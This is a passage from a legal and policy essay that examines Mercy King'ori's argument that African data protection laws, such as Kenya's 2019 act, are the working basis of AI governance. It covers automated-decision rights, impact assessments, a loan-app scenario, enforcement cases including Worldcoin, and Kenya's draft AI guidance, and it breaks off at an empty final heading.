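# Mercy King'ori on African data protection laws as a basis for AI governance

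## What King'ori argues

Mercy King'ori is based in Nairobi and leads the Africa work of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a US-based think tank on privacy policy. Her work at FPF since 2024 supports the view that, although most African countries have no statute on artificial intelligence (AI), most have a data protection law, and these laws already cover much of the AI that makes or shapes decisions about people.

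The argument is spread across three texts, none of which presents it in full. *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, by Akana and King'ori, analyses the plan that the African Union adopted in July 2024. *Africa's Data Protection Reforms*, a March 2026 study of seven countries by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), appears among King'ori's posts on FPF's website. TechCabal, an African technology news site, interviewed her for *Why African countries are using data protection laws as backdoor*, published on March 19, 2026.

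King'ori earned a law degree from Strathmore University in Nairobi in 2019, with a thesis on privacy law in Kenya's internet banking industry. Her staff page, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF)'s *Mercy King’ori*, also lists work on lending apps and on Kenya's digital ID card. FPF is a non-profit that brings together companies, officials, academics and civil society, and companies active in the region can pay to join its Africa Council. Membership costs US$5,000 a year and includes quarterly calls, direct access to FPF's experts and a chance to influence FPF's activities, according to FPF's *The FPF Africa Team*. A business that must obey these laws can therefore pay to join the organisation that interprets them, which is a reason for caution where FPF's account is the only one available.

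### The laws behind the argument

Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable living person, such as a repayment record or video footage of their face. A data protection law sets conditions on collecting and using it. The controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data, has the main duties. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a bank scores loan applicants with software that a cloud company runs for it, the bank is the controller and the cloud company is the processor.

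The laws differ in the duties they place on controllers and processors. Botswana's 2018 act treated processors as mere agents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but the 2024 act that replaced it gives them their own obligations. The new act also introduced the data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people that controllers must complete before high-risk processing begins. Data protection authorities, public bodies whose powers vary by country, enforce the laws. Seychelles' authority can audit organisations, issue enforcement notices and impose fines.

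Much of this comes from Europe. Mauritius drew heavily on the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive for its first law, in 2004, and then amended the law twice to bring it closer to the Directive. It hoped the European Commission would recognise its protection as adequate, which would make it easier for European firms to send data to Mauritian outsourcing companies. The EU has since replaced the Directive with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), though some African countries still have laws based on the Directive. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts automated decision-making, meaning decisions made about a person by machine without meaningful human involvement. According to FPF, most African provisions on the subject mimic that article. This borrowing helps explain why African statutes with no mention of AI contain a rule on automated decisions.

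Recent counts put the number of African countries with a data protection law at 44 or 45. Strathmore University's technology law centre, CIPIT, counted 44 of 54 countries in April 2026, with 37 operational authorities, in *Data Governance Across Africa* (2026). It also counted seven countries with no general data protection law, which leaves three unexplained. Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (January & February 2026)* (2026) gave a count of "about 45" after Burundi's National Assembly adopted a law on January 15, and expected bills to advance in seven more countries, including Liberia and South Sudan. The payments company Yellow Card also counted 45, according to Nairametrics' *Businesses face compliance surge as 45 African countries enact data laws* (2026). These are counts of enacted laws, and an enacted law may go unimplemented. Seychelles, for example, passed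 a data protection act in 2002 and never implemented it before replacing it in 2023.

### Four premises

Put in order, the argument has four premises:

1. AI that affects people usually processes personal data.
2. The data protection laws in force restrict automated decisions about people and other risky processing.
3. Authorities exist to enforce those laws.
4. Few or no AI acts, meaning separate statutes written to regulate AI, are in force.

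From these it follows that data protection law is the working basis of AI governance in most of Africa.

The premise about personal data is a reconstruction. In 2024 Akana and King'ori relayed the African Union's concern about AI systems that gather vast amounts of personal data, but the step from there to regulation appears in TechCabal, in the reporter's words: AI applications depend on personal data, so rules on data offer a natural way to control AI. King'ori's other claims need this step, because a data protection law does not apply to a system that uses no personal data. The premise is close to a truism for AI that judges individuals, since a lender cannot score a borrower without data about the borrower. But a model that forecasts rainfall does not need personal data, so the argument can cover much of AI but not all of it.

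King'ori and Akana wrote, rather cautiously, that "some" African data protection laws restrict automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. Dorcas Tsebee and Ridwan Oloyede of Tech Hive Advisory found such a rule in most of the laws they counted. Their undated article for the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, is titled *DPAs and AI regulation in Africa* ("DPAs" are data protection authorities). Of the 39 laws in their count, 35 recognised a right not to be subject to automated decision-making, and 32 made fairness a principle of data processing. A right in a statute may still have wide exceptions, so the count doesn't show how strong the protection is.

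King'ori has also expressed growing confidence in data protection authorities. In 2024 she and Akana found few enforcement actions specific to AI, citing Senegal and Morocco, whose authorities had acted against facial recognition, but expected a fuller picture as the laws matured. By March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum was writing that authorities already address new AI technologies under national data protection law, through guidance or enforcement. The reporter at TechCabal went further and called data protection "the primary instrument for now". The Republic of Congo inaugurated an authority early in 2026, but governments can also dissolve them. A few months later, Niger's government approved a decree that dissolves its authority and transfers the work to the ministries of justice and the interior, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (May & June)*.

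FPF also makes a narrower version of the claim that there are no AI acts. Its March study found no AI-specific laws on the continent that guide the development and deployment of high-risk AI systems. Later evidence from two large countries is consistent with this. Buza and Taha (2026), in *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach*, reported in August that Nigeria had not enacted a standalone AI law. In Kenya, a Senate committee has advised the chamber to shelve this year's AI bill until the country has a national policy, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, published on December 4.

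It is still safer to say that African countries have "few or no" AI laws than that they have "none". Mauritius, for example, has approved binding regulations on the use of AI in higher education, though these cover only one sector. Yellow Card's report, as summarised by Nairametrics, named Nigeria, Angola, Morocco and Namibia as countries advancing enforceable AI laws. The premise that few or no such laws exist is the one most likely to become outdated.

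Other authors have independently reached much the same conclusion as King'ori. Tsebee and Oloyede expect data protection authorities to become "proxy regulators" of AI. Davis and Trott, in an article on South Africa, write that data protection laws are the only binding domestic legislation in most African states that addresses automated decision-making in any form, which is a stronger claim than any in King'ori's three texts. They are also more worried about how well these laws suit AI. They point out that AI can infer things about people who never consented to the processing, and that because AI uses so much data, firms benefit from ignoring data minimisation, the principle that a controller should collect no more data than it needs.

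A "working basis" is the law that an authority can apply today to an automated decision about a person. It need not be the only law that applies to AI, and the premises don't establish whether it works well. Buza and Taha, for example, describe a Nigerian framework that also includes strategy documents, other general laws and sector-specific rules.

### What the African Union wrote, and what King'ori added

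The 2024 analysis by Akana and King'ori partly reports the African Union's view, but it gives data protection more prominence than the African Union did. The African Union's Executive Council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy proposes five kinds of governance activity, the first of which is applying and amending existing laws. Personal data protection is fifth among the nine types of law it lists, after intellectual property, electronic transactions, whistleblowing and access to information, and before cybersecurity, consumer protection, competition and the inclusion of particular groups. The strategy describes enacting and fully implementing all of these laws as "a crucial first step to governing AI in Africa". Governments are then to review whether amendments could guard against harms from AI, and to look for gaps, such as labour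 protection for gig workers or the approval of AI as a medical device.

Akana and King’ori reduce the nine types to four and put data protection first. They also report that the Strategy describes data protection laws as crucial to AI's data-related concerns. This is a defensible reading of the whole document, because the African Union returns to personal data several times, but the emphasis is that of Akana and King’ori, who are both privacy specialists. They also add the point about restrictions on automated processing and the remarks on enforcement, neither of which appears in the Strategy's passage on existing laws. In their subtitle, they claim only that data protection and governance laws are "set to play a key role" in AI regulation.

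King'ori also acknowledges that the African Union's AI Strategy calls for legal protection against algorithmic bias and discrimination beyond what data protection offers, and for member states to set up independent institutions to oversee the use of AI. A government that fully followed the Strategy could end up with both a well-enforced data protection law and an AI act.

King'ori's argument rests in practice on some 45 separate national statutes, and depends little on the African Union's own data protection treaty. That treaty, the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity, electronic commerce and personal data, dates from 2014 but entered into force only on June 8, 2023, after the fifteenth ratification. With 15 of 55 member states having ratified it, Akana and King'ori judged its influence limited. The Democratic Republic of Congo, Madagascar and Lesotho have since ratified it, according to Tech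 Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026), which makes at least 18, and the African Union plans to revise the text. West Africa's regional bloc, ECOWAS, has a data protection act that binds its members, but the Future of Privacy Forum describes the influence of regional blocs on national laws as historically minimal.

### "Backdoor" and "de facto"

The terms "backdoor" and "de facto" have both been used in connection with this argument, but neither is demonstrably King'ori's. TechCabal ran its interview under a headline about data protection laws as a "backdoor" to regulate AI, and credited the word to analysts at FPF. The word does not appear in King'ori's quoted remarks or in the FPF study, though someone at FPF may have said it in conversation. "De facto" is even less closely tied to her, since it appears to be the news site AlgeriaTech's own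 gloss. The site called data protection legislation "the de facto AI governance tool across the continent" when it summarised Yellow Card's figures.

"Backdoor" also changes the claim, because it suggests that governments are deliberately amending data protection law to add AI rules. That claim is independent of the four premises, which concern laws already in force that apply to AI whether or not any legislator had it in mind.

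For the claim about amendments, the FPF study offers less support than TechCabal drew from it. TechCabal presented the backdoor approach as becoming the defining feature of a second wave of African digital policy. In the study itself, FPF names AI as one of three notable drivers of reform, next to making foreign companies accountable locally and matching international rules. Angola is the only one of the seven countries where AI drives the reform, and Ghana's bill takes in AI along with other new technologies. The remaining five had other things on their minds:

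- Nigeria's two bills would make social media companies open local offices and put new duties on app developers.
- Kenya's proposals follow a parliamentary inquiry into Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises, and complaints about procedure.
- Mauritius wants outsourcing business.
- Botswana and Seychelles were replacing laws with large practical gaps.

The study lists Ghana among the reforming countries. TechCabal's list of seven has South Africa instead, although FPF cites South Africa as having proposed a standalone AI law.

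### The limit King'ori sets

King'ori limited the claim herself in the interview, describing data protection and privacy as a single topic within governance and saying there was a realisation that "current data protection laws really don't cover all aspects of digital governance". The TechCabal reporter, not King'ori, adds that governments are filling the gap by expanding existing laws. Her remark was about digital governance, a wider field than AI, and she did not say which harms from AI fall outside the laws. She also had doubts about the regulators' capacity, which is a separate problem because regulators may lack the staff to inspect a system even when the law covers it.

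The March study is more specific about AI, though here FPF is reporting governments' views. Many national AI strategies describe data protection law as useful for responsible AI, and some add that its provisions on automated decision-making may not be enough. In its policy framework, South Africa therefore considers an AI act to complement its data protection law.

Okolo, Abiero and Musoni are less confident that governments have connected the two subjects at all. Their more recent survey, *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, published on November 25, 2026, finds that progress on data protection regimes and AI strategies is uneven and that policymakers have yet to deal properly with how far AI and data governance depend on each other. If they are right, how far data protection law reaches AI depends less on national strategies than on each statute's wording and how authorities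 and courts read it.

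## What the laws require when AI decides about people

King'ori's argument holds only if data protection laws restrict what AI may do to a person, so the wording of those laws matters. The three most important provisions are a right concerning automated decisions, the rules on profiling, and the duty to carry out an impact assessment. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as creditworthiness. A system can fall under one of these provisions but not the others.

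### What triggers each provision

Kenya's version of the right concerning automated decisions, in section 35 of the *Data Protection Act* (2019), protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or significantly affect them. It covers a bank closing an account because its software flagged the owner, but not a music app picking the next song, because that choice has no significant effect.

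Profiling can happen without any decision. Kenya's act defines it as the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, in particular to analyse or predict things such as health, pregnancy, belief, behaviour or movements. A shop whose software guesses from purchases that a customer is pregnant is profiling her, even if the shop never acts on the guess. A decision can also be automated without profiling, as when a website turns away everyone who gives an age under 18. The act does not prohibit profiling. Section 35 mentions it, and the act's general rules on fairness, purpose and accuracy apply to it as they do to any other use of personal data.

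Section 31 of Kenya's Data Protection Act requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The requirement applies even if nobody has complained and the software makes no decisions. The *Data Protection (General) Regulations*, which Kenya adopted in 2021 to put the act into operation, list large-scale monitoring of public places as a high-risk operation.

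### How the wording varies

Other countries' acts differ from Kenya's in ways that matter to the person affected. *Strengthening Data Protection in Africa* (Andere and Kathure, 2024), a report for the digital rights group Access Now, describes the South African act. *Automated Decision-Making Policies in Africa* (Orero and Kaaniru, 2023), a policy brief from CIPIT, covers Ghana and Nigeria.

| Act | Automated decisions | Exceptions | Impact assessment |
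|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2019 | Section 35: right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or significant effects | Contract, authorising law, consent | Section 31 |
| Nigeria, 2023 | Section 37: a similar right | Contract, authorising law, consent | Section 28 |
| South Africa, 2013 | Section 71: a similar right, but only where the processing is meant to profile the person | Contract, authorising law or code of conduct | None in the act |
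| Ghana, 2012 | Section 41: a person can require the controller not to rely on automated processing alone | Contract, law | None in the act |

South Africa's section 71 covers only processing "intended to provide a profile of such person" (quoted in Davis and Trott, 2024, *The regulation of artificial intelligence through data protection laws*), so an automatic age limit could fall outside it. But its contract exception gives people who are refused more protection than Kenya's does. A company may automate a decision connected with a contract if it has met the person's request. If it has not, it must let the person make representations and must explain enough of the logic for them to do so.

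King'ori's organisation, the Future of Privacy Forum, appears to understate Ghana's law. It wrote that the 2012 act "only required notification" when a decision involved automated decision-making. According to Orero and Kaaniru, people can also ask a controller at any time to ensure that no significant decision about them is based on automated processing alone. After a notification they can object, and the controller must then tell them what steps it will take. This protection is weaker than Kenya's, which does not depend on a request.

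In an IAPP article, Tsebee and Oloyede count 35 laws out of 39 that include a right concerning automated decisions. The latest event mentioned in the article suggests that the count dates from April 2024 or later. In March 2023, Davis and Trott had found 30 such provisions among 38 laws and drafts. Tsebee and Oloyede's count is not entirely independent of King'ori, who is listed as a contributor to their separate report on AI regulation.

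A few laws go further than any of the four in the table. According to Davis and Trott, Benin's law requires the authority's prior approval for automated processing that is likely to exclude people from a right, a service or a contract. It also provides for a public list of the automated procedures in use.

Some countries have only recently required impact assessments. Botswana's 2018 act required controllers to notify the regulator before automated processing, but they did not have to assess the risks until the 2024 act. Seychelles' 2002 act relied on registering "data users" and "computer bureaux" and imposed few duties on how they operated, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The 2023 act dropped registration and requires controllers to keep internal records, demonstrate compliance and assess high-risk processing in advance. This matters for AI because an assessment describes what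 controllers plan to do with data, while a register gives an authority little more than a list of who handles it.

In October 2021 Kenya's High Court quashed the government's decision to roll out a national digital identity card, the Huduma card, because the government had not first carried out the required impact assessment. CIPIT's *A Comparative Perspective On Privacy Safeguards in Kenya and Uganda Data Protection* (2026) interprets the judgment to mean that any high-risk system needs such an assessment to be legal. The case did not concern AI, but the same reasoning would apply to a large AI system that uses personal data.

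### A loan app refuses an applicant

Loan apps show how the provisions work together. Many in Kenya decide whom to lend to by analysing data from the applicant's phone. A 2021 CIPIT study by Grace Mutung'u and Kevin Muchwat, *Privacy & Data Protection Practices of Digital Lending Apps in Kenya*, examined seven: Tala, Branch, Okash, KCB, Equity's Eazzy Banking, Timiza and Lioncash.

Mutung'u and Muchwat listed the permissions each app required, read the privacy policies, and ran the apps on a Google Pixel phone with a tool that recorded which servers they contacted at start-up. Kenyan law prohibits intercepting traffic, so the researchers could see where an app connected but not what it sent.

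All seven apps had access to the phone's contacts and location, and most could read text messages. Branch could record audio through the microphone. Okash could change calendar events and email the guests without the borrower's knowledge. Four of the apps connected to Facebook at start-up, and Tala also connected to the advertising and analytics companies Adjust, Braze and Amplitude. The study concluded that the apps did not comply with the act. The evidence for excessive collection is strong, since the permissions are on record. The finding that lenders passed data about borrowers' behaviour to marketing companies is inferred from the connections.

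Suppose that a lender now builds an app of this kind, and that it refuses an applicant.

**Before launch**, a lender that meets the registration thresholds must register with the Data Commissioner, who heads Kenya's data protection authority. It needs a lawful ground for using the data, most likely the applicant's consent or the need to take steps before entering into a contract. As far as practicable, it must tell applicants what data it collects, why, and who else will receive it. It may collect only what that purpose requires, and it must give a valid explanation if it asks for information about family or private affairs.

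The lender must also make an impact assessment, because the regulations, as published by Kenya Law, classify automated decisions that use profiling and have significant effects as high-risk. The lender describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate and what risks it poses to applicants, and sets out its safeguards. The act requires the lender to submit the report sixty days before processing begins. The authority can recommend changes, but if the lender hears nothing within sixty days, the regulations treat the assessment as approved. King'ori's main worry about regulators is their capacity, and a staff shortage could mean that a scoring system is approved without anyone at the authority having read the assessment.

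None of the seven apps had a published assessment in 2021. The lenders may still have made assessments, because the regulations allow publication but do not require it.

The app scores the applicant and refuses the loan without human involvement. A refusal very probably counts as a significant effect, though the act does not define the phrase. The lender will argue that the contract or consent exception applies. If one does, the applicant loses the right not to be subject to the decision, but the lender must still notify the applicant in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that the decision was based solely on automated processing.

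The regulations also require meaningful information about the logic involved, appropriate statistical methods, and processing that eliminates discriminatory effects and bias. TechCabal cites a July 2025 audit of ten credit-scoring algorithms in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa that found consistent bias against small businesses led by women. One Nigerian lender's training data led to a loan approval rate 23% lower for women than for men, although women had a 17% better repayment record. A Kenyan lender with those results would probably breach the rule on bias, even if its applicants had consented to the processing.

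If the applicant asks the lender to reconsider a refusal, the lender must do so or make a new decision that is not based solely on automated processing. It must then tell the applicant in writing what it did and what the outcome was. The act sets no fixed deadline, only "a reasonable period of time", whereas people in Uganda have 21 days from notification to ask for reconsideration, according to CIPIT. If the lender ignores the request, the applicant can complain to the Data Commissioner, who can investigate, summon witnesses and impose fines. Appeals go to the High Court.

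The applicant therefore has a right to a notice, an explanation and a review of the decision, but no right to the loan. In 2021 borrowers lacked even these protections. Mutung'u and Muchwat found that lending apps told borrowers they analysed data to determine creditworthiness, but offered no explicit way to challenge the result. After Kenya's central bank barred app-only lenders from the credit information system in April 2020, some of them suspended the loan limits of customers who had always repaid on time, without notice.

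### Hard cases

The lender might hire a clerk who looks at each score for two seconds and approves whatever the software recommends. Kenya's regulations define an automated individual decision as one made "without any human involvement". On a literal reading, the clerk's click exempts the loan from the duties on logic, bias and human intervention. The act uses "solely" instead, so a court could more easily disregard a token approval. South African law is no clearer. Davis and Trott could not tell whether human confirmation of a machine's decision would satisfy section 71, and the country's authority had issued no guidelines on the question when they wrote. Andere and Kathure doubt that even genuine human review is enough, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output.

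Even with the clerk involved, the app still profiles applicants and processes personal data on a large scale, which is enough on its own to require an impact assessment. The lender must also follow the general principles of fairness and accuracy.

The exceptions give lenders a broader way to avoid the rule on automated decisions. An applicant who taps "I agree" may have consented to the automated decision along with everything else. Kenya's act requires the lender to prove consent, and one test of whether consent was freely given is whether the lender made the loan conditional on data it did not need. An app that demands access to the applicant's calendar would struggle to pass that test. The contract exception depends on whether the automated decision is "necessary". A lender that pays out small sums within minutes will say that it is, while an applicant can answer that banks assessed loans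 by hand for generations. Courts had given little guidance by 2023, when Orero and Kaaniru found no substantive case law on automated decisions.

Public bodies can rely on an authorising law instead, if it contains suitable safeguards. This could matter for Kenya's Affordable Housing Programme. According to Andere and Kathure, its guidelines provide for fully automated credit decisions based on device metadata, email, social media and psychometric profiles. The constitution also gives applicants some protection by requiring administrative action to be lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair.

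The right concerning automated decisions does not help people mentioned in text scraped from the internet to train a model, because training involves no decision about them. But text about an identifiable person is personal data, and copying and storing it counts as processing. Kenya's act, as published by Kenya Law, applies to foreign companies that process the data of people located in Kenya. Controllers must normally collect data directly from the person it concerns, unless that person has deliberately made it public. This exception would cover a blogger's own posts but not a stranger's comments about the blogger. The act also restricts commercial use of personal data without express consent or legal authority.

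This is strict as written, but its weak point is the duty to inform people, which applies only "in so far as practicable". A developer that has scraped millions of pages will say that informing people is not practicable. Davis and Trott add that consent is difficult to withdraw once an AI system has incorporated the data.

The loan app also gathers information about people who never installed it. Based on app permissions, CIPIT's lending study inferred that apps that read users' messages collect communications from people with no connection to the lender. Suppose the software infers from an applicant's messages that her brother is behind on his rent. Kenya's definition of personal data covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which seems broad enough to include the inference. The lender has profiled the brother without his consent, so it would need another legal ground,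 such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm to him. He could object to the processing or demand a correction, but he is unlikely to learn of it. Section 35 does not help him either, because the lender has made no decision about him.

### Two critics and King'ori's possible answers

Davis and Trott argue that South Africa's act only partly addresses the risks of AI. One gap is that the act does not specify the status of inferred information. Inferences are only probably true, so a predictable share will be false, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that data should be accurate. Another gap concerns de-identified data, which the act covers only if a "reasonably foreseeable" method could trace them back to a person. AI makes such tracing easier, and the act does not specify whether a company must foresee what a better-equipped recipient could do.

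Their most damaging point is that South African companies have no duty to tell people when a machine alone has made a decision about them, so they cannot know when to use their right. They also cite research in which some of the country's largest companies could not give meaningful answers to people who asked about automated processing of their data.

Davis and Trott expect these findings to apply to other African countries with comparable provisions. The findings on inferred information and the word "solely" do, but the finding on notification applies much less, since Kenya and Ghana both require notification.

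Hennemann, in *African data protection laws and artificial intelligence*, worries that such laws may also be too strict. The chapter, completed in January 2021, compares Kenya, Tunisia, Mauritius, South Africa and Ghana, chosen partly because they led Africa in a 2019 ranking of governments' readiness for AI. None had data protection rules specific to AI. Their laws regulated it only "along the way", through general rules on data. Hennemann warns that a uniform right against automated decisions could block everyday ones, and doubts that explanations help when even simple algorithms are too complex to explain. Hennemann advises African lawmakers against merely copying the GDPR, and suggests basing rules on risk and protecting the privacy of groups as well as individuals, in keeping with *ubuntu*, the idea that a person is a person through other people.

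The comparison predates Kenya's regulations, which do set detailed duties on automated decisions. The fear that the laws will block too many automated decisions also seems exaggerated for lending, where the exceptions allow most of them. Group privacy is the more useful idea because it could protect people like the applicant's brother, whom rights against individual decisions don't cover.

King'ori does not reply to either work in her three texts, but much of the criticism is compatible with her position. She claims that these laws are the working basis of AI governance, and Davis and Trott agree that they are the main way in which African countries regulate AI. She has also conceded that the laws do not cover everything, and she described them to TechCabal as "dynamic". Hennemann advises moving beyond general rules, and the Future of Privacy Forum has singled out Angola's draft article on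 credit scoring for addressing a specific local problem.

The premise that the laws restrict automated decisions is harder to defend as it stands. For a Kenyan lender with valid consent, the act mostly sets procedures to follow, and under a literal reading of the regulations, the lender can avoid several of them by having a clerk click to approve each decision. The general duties, including fairness, data minimisation and the impact assessment, are harder to avoid. King'ori's case would be stronger if it rested on those duties, most of which apply whether or not a machine makes the final decision.

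## How authorities have applied the laws to AI

African authorities have dealt with AI mainly through general duties such as consent and impact assessment. They did not visibly use the right concerning automated decisions in any of the best-known cases, though it seems the obvious tool. Several of those cases did not involve AI.

| Case | Was AI involved? | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco, 2019–2020: moratorium on facial recognition | Yes | A need to control the technology |
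| Senegal, 2023: refusal of facial recognition for monitoring employees | Yes | Privacy risks |
| Kenya, 2023: fine on the digital lender Mulla Pride | No sign of it | Misuse of contact details |
| Kenya, 2023–2026: Worldcoin | Partly | Registration, impact assessment, consent, transfers abroad |
| Kenya, 2023: fine on Roma School | No | Photographs of pupils posted without parental consent |
| Nigeria, 2025: fine on MultiChoice | No | Intrusive processing and transfers abroad |

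TechCabal's article on data protection laws as a "backdoor" to AI regulation cites the fines on Roma School and on MultiChoice, a pay-television company. Both are general data protection cases, so they are evidence that the authorities in Kenya and Nigeria will impose fines, but not that either authority has examined an AI system.

### Facial recognition and health data

In 2024, Akana and King'ori gave two examples of authorities applying these laws to AI, Morocco's and Senegal's. The dates here come from Tsebee and Oloyede's article for the IAPP. Morocco's authority imposed a seven-month moratorium on facial recognition in 2019 and later extended it to the end of 2020. It also published two opinions on the technology in 2020. In 2023, a company in Senegal applied to monitor its employees with facial recognition. Senegal's authority refused because of the privacy risks and issued a directive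 limiting the use of biometric data at work.

Tsebee and Oloyede name no statutory provision for either action. Recognising a face is not in itself a decision about a person, so the right concerning automated decisions would apply only if the software then made one, for example by docking the pay of a worker it had failed to recognise. In Senegal the authority could also decide before the company used the system, without having to inspect any software or find an employee who had suffered harm.

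Mauritius's authority published a guide to data protection for health data and AI solutions in 2020. The guide is directly about AI, but it only offers advice. Much of the other activity described in the IAPP article also involved no penalties. For example, Senegal's authority invited public contributions on emerging technologies, including AI.

### Kenya's digital lenders

The Future of Privacy Forum writes that AI credit scoring has led to "several landmark enforcement decisions" in some countries. Its example is Kenya, where it says there have been numerous such decisions, some against repeat offenders. This wording suggests that the Kenyan authority penalised lenders for how their software scored people.

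The authority fined Mulla Pride, which ran the apps KeCredit and Faircash, in September 2023 because the company had obtained names and phone numbers from third parties and used them for threatening messages and calls. The violation did not depend on whether loan approvals were automated, and section 35 of the act, on automated decisions, played no part in the case. One case can't establish the grounds for all the others, but the Forum gives no example of a decision about a credit score, so its link between AI scoring and enforcement remains unproven.

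A lending app that reads a phone's contact list can use it to score an applicant and, later, to shame a borrower who pays late, so a rule against collecting the list would prevent both uses.

Another regulator, Kenya's central bank, may end up supervising the scoring itself, at least in banks. It has warned banks to seek approval before they use AI to approve or reject loans, Brian Ngugi reports in *Banks must seek approval before using AI to reject or approve loans*.

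### Worldcoin

The Worldcoin dispute is much better documented because it ended in a High Court judgment. The project scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to create a digital ID. In Kenya, it gave new users cryptocurrency worth about KSh7,000 and registered more than 350,000 people within a week of its launch, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*.

The authority suspended the project's operations in 2023. That August, a Nairobi court ordered a halt to new processing of biometric data until it decided the case, as JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) reported. On September 6, the authority found two companies behind the project, the American and German arms of Tools for Humanity, liable for breaching the right to privacy.

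The judgment came on May 5, 2025, in the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). The court found that Worldcoin's companies and their Kenyan agent had:

- collected iris and facial scans without first registering properly (section 18);
- failed to make the required impact assessment (section 31), although the companies said they had submitted one;
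- obtained consent that was neither free nor informed, because the tokens induced it and Orb operators often accepted the terms on users' behalf;
- sent the data abroad without showing that adequate safeguards were in place.

The court banned the companies from collecting more biometric data without an impact assessment and valid consent, and ordered them to erase the data they had collected within seven days, under the Data Commissioner's supervision. The authority confirmed the deletion on January 20, 2026, more than eight months after the judgment, according to The Star's *Institute welcomes deletion of unlawful data by Worldcoin*.

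Tsebee and Oloyede describe Worldcoin as a combination of blockchain technology and AI, but the court's reasons would also apply to a company that kept ordinary photographs of people's eyes in a database. The provisions listed at the start of the judgment do not include Section 35.

The authority was only partly responsible for this outcome, since civil society groups, including the Katiba Institute, brought the case and named the Data Commissioner as a respondent. The judgment refers to a directive of June 23, 2022, in which the Commissioner told the companies to restrict their processing. They replied that they would continue. The Katiba Institute had also brought the case against the Huduma identity card, *Republic v Joe Mucheru* (2021), in which the High Court of Kenya enforced the same duty to carry out an impact assessment.

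The Worldcoin judgment may make such cases easier to bring. The companies argued that the groups should have complained to the authority first, but the court held that the groups could sue directly because section 56 of the act reserves complaints for people whose own data are at stake. This matters for AI because an organisation that tests several lenders might detect that a model is biased, which a rejected applicant can rarely do.

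### The Kenyan authority's draft guidance

In July 2026 Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner set out how it interprets the 2019 act for AI in general in its *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence*. The note covers companies and public bodies that develop, buy or use AI systems that process personal data. It is a draft with no commencement date (PPC Land, *Kenya forces impact assessments on recommendation engines and 7 other AI uses*).

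The authority treats risk scores, behavioural profiles and predictions as personal data because they relate to identifiable people. Davis and Trott found the status of such inferences unsettled in South African law. Under the authority's position, a loan applicant could ask to see the score as well as the data behind it, and could have the score reviewed if those data were wrong.

Loan apps would face tighter limits under the draft. The authority treats contact lists and social media activity as unnecessary for assessing creditworthiness, so a lender that collects them violates data minimisation. It also considers consent inappropriate where people must give it to use a service, as they must with most loan apps. A lender could still rely on the contract, but only for the financial data it needs to assess the application. The draft is not quite consistent, because in one case study a lender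 scores people on "mobile transaction data and social metadata", and the authority lists the lender's duties without objecting to the metadata.

The draft would also cover decisions in which a clerk approves whatever the software recommends. The authority reads the regulations' phrase "without any human involvement" as "without any meaningful human involvement". This reading is more sensible than the literal one, but a guidance note cannot amend regulations, and a lender could still argue for the literal wording in court. Under the draft, whoever hears a challenge to a decision must also have the power to reverse it.

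Elsewhere in the draft, the authority goes further than the act. In the passage on section 35, it omits the exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and consent, and tells organisations to ensure that no significant decision is solely automated. It then lists safeguards for such decisions, which would be pointless if the act banned them all. PPC Land found a similar problem with data protection officers, who monitor compliance within their organisation. Under the act an organisation "may" appoint one, but the draft's table of high-risk uses makes an officer mandatory for health diagnostics and biometric recognition.

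On impact assessments the authority sorts twelve uses of AI into three groups:

- Eight always need an assessment, among them credit scoring, recruitment screening, fraud detection in payments and content recommendation on consumer platforms.
- Three, such as an internal spam filter, need one unless the organisation documents that the risk is low.
- Software that predicts when industrial machines will need maintenance, and uses no personal data, needs none.

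The rules for developers of AI models are strict in some respects and lenient in others. Developers may not train a model on personal data merely because the data are public, and a public hospital may not simply pass patient records to a company building a commercial diagnostic tool. People can also demand that their data be erased from the training data when the act's conditions are met. But if removing the data from a trained model is not technically feasible, the developer may leave them there, provided it documents why and takes other measures to reduce the risk. This is a large concession, since the developer itself judges what is feasible.

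### What CIPESA criticised

CIPESA, a civil society group that works on technology policy in East and Southern Africa, called the draft a positive step but asked for many changes, which Kambua summarises in *CIPESA Weighs in on Kenya's Draft Guidance Notes on AI*. Two of the most persuasive requests address omissions. The table of high-risk uses leaves out AI in political communication, such as targeted messages to voters, although Kenya holds a general election in 2027. The draft also focuses on people who use AI systems or are subject to them, and neglects the Kenyan data annotators and content moderators whose work helps train the models. CIPESA wants these workers' data rights to cover employers' records of their performance.

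Some of the other criticisms are only partly right. The authority requires an impact assessment, and either explicit consent or a basis in statute, for biometric recognition of any kind. CIPESA objects that the draft leaves the analysis of stored images unregulated, but the gap is narrower: the draft prohibits real-time biometric surveillance without legal authority and has no equally explicit ban for stored images. CIPESA also warns against ignoring the algorithms that select what people see on social media. The draft requires an impact assessment for these algorithms, and periodic audits of deployed AI systems in general, although its table of high-risk uses omits social media feeds.

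CIPESA asked that organisations submit their impact assessments before processing biometric data. The act already requires them to do this sixty days before any high-risk processing. But the draft's compliance checklist falls short of this requirement, because it lists only documenting the assessment and keeping it for inspection.

CIPESA also fears that the rules on sending data abroad could cut Kenyan users off from foreign cloud services. The act itself sets these rules, so the authority can do little more than interpret them generously.

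### Can the authorities cope?

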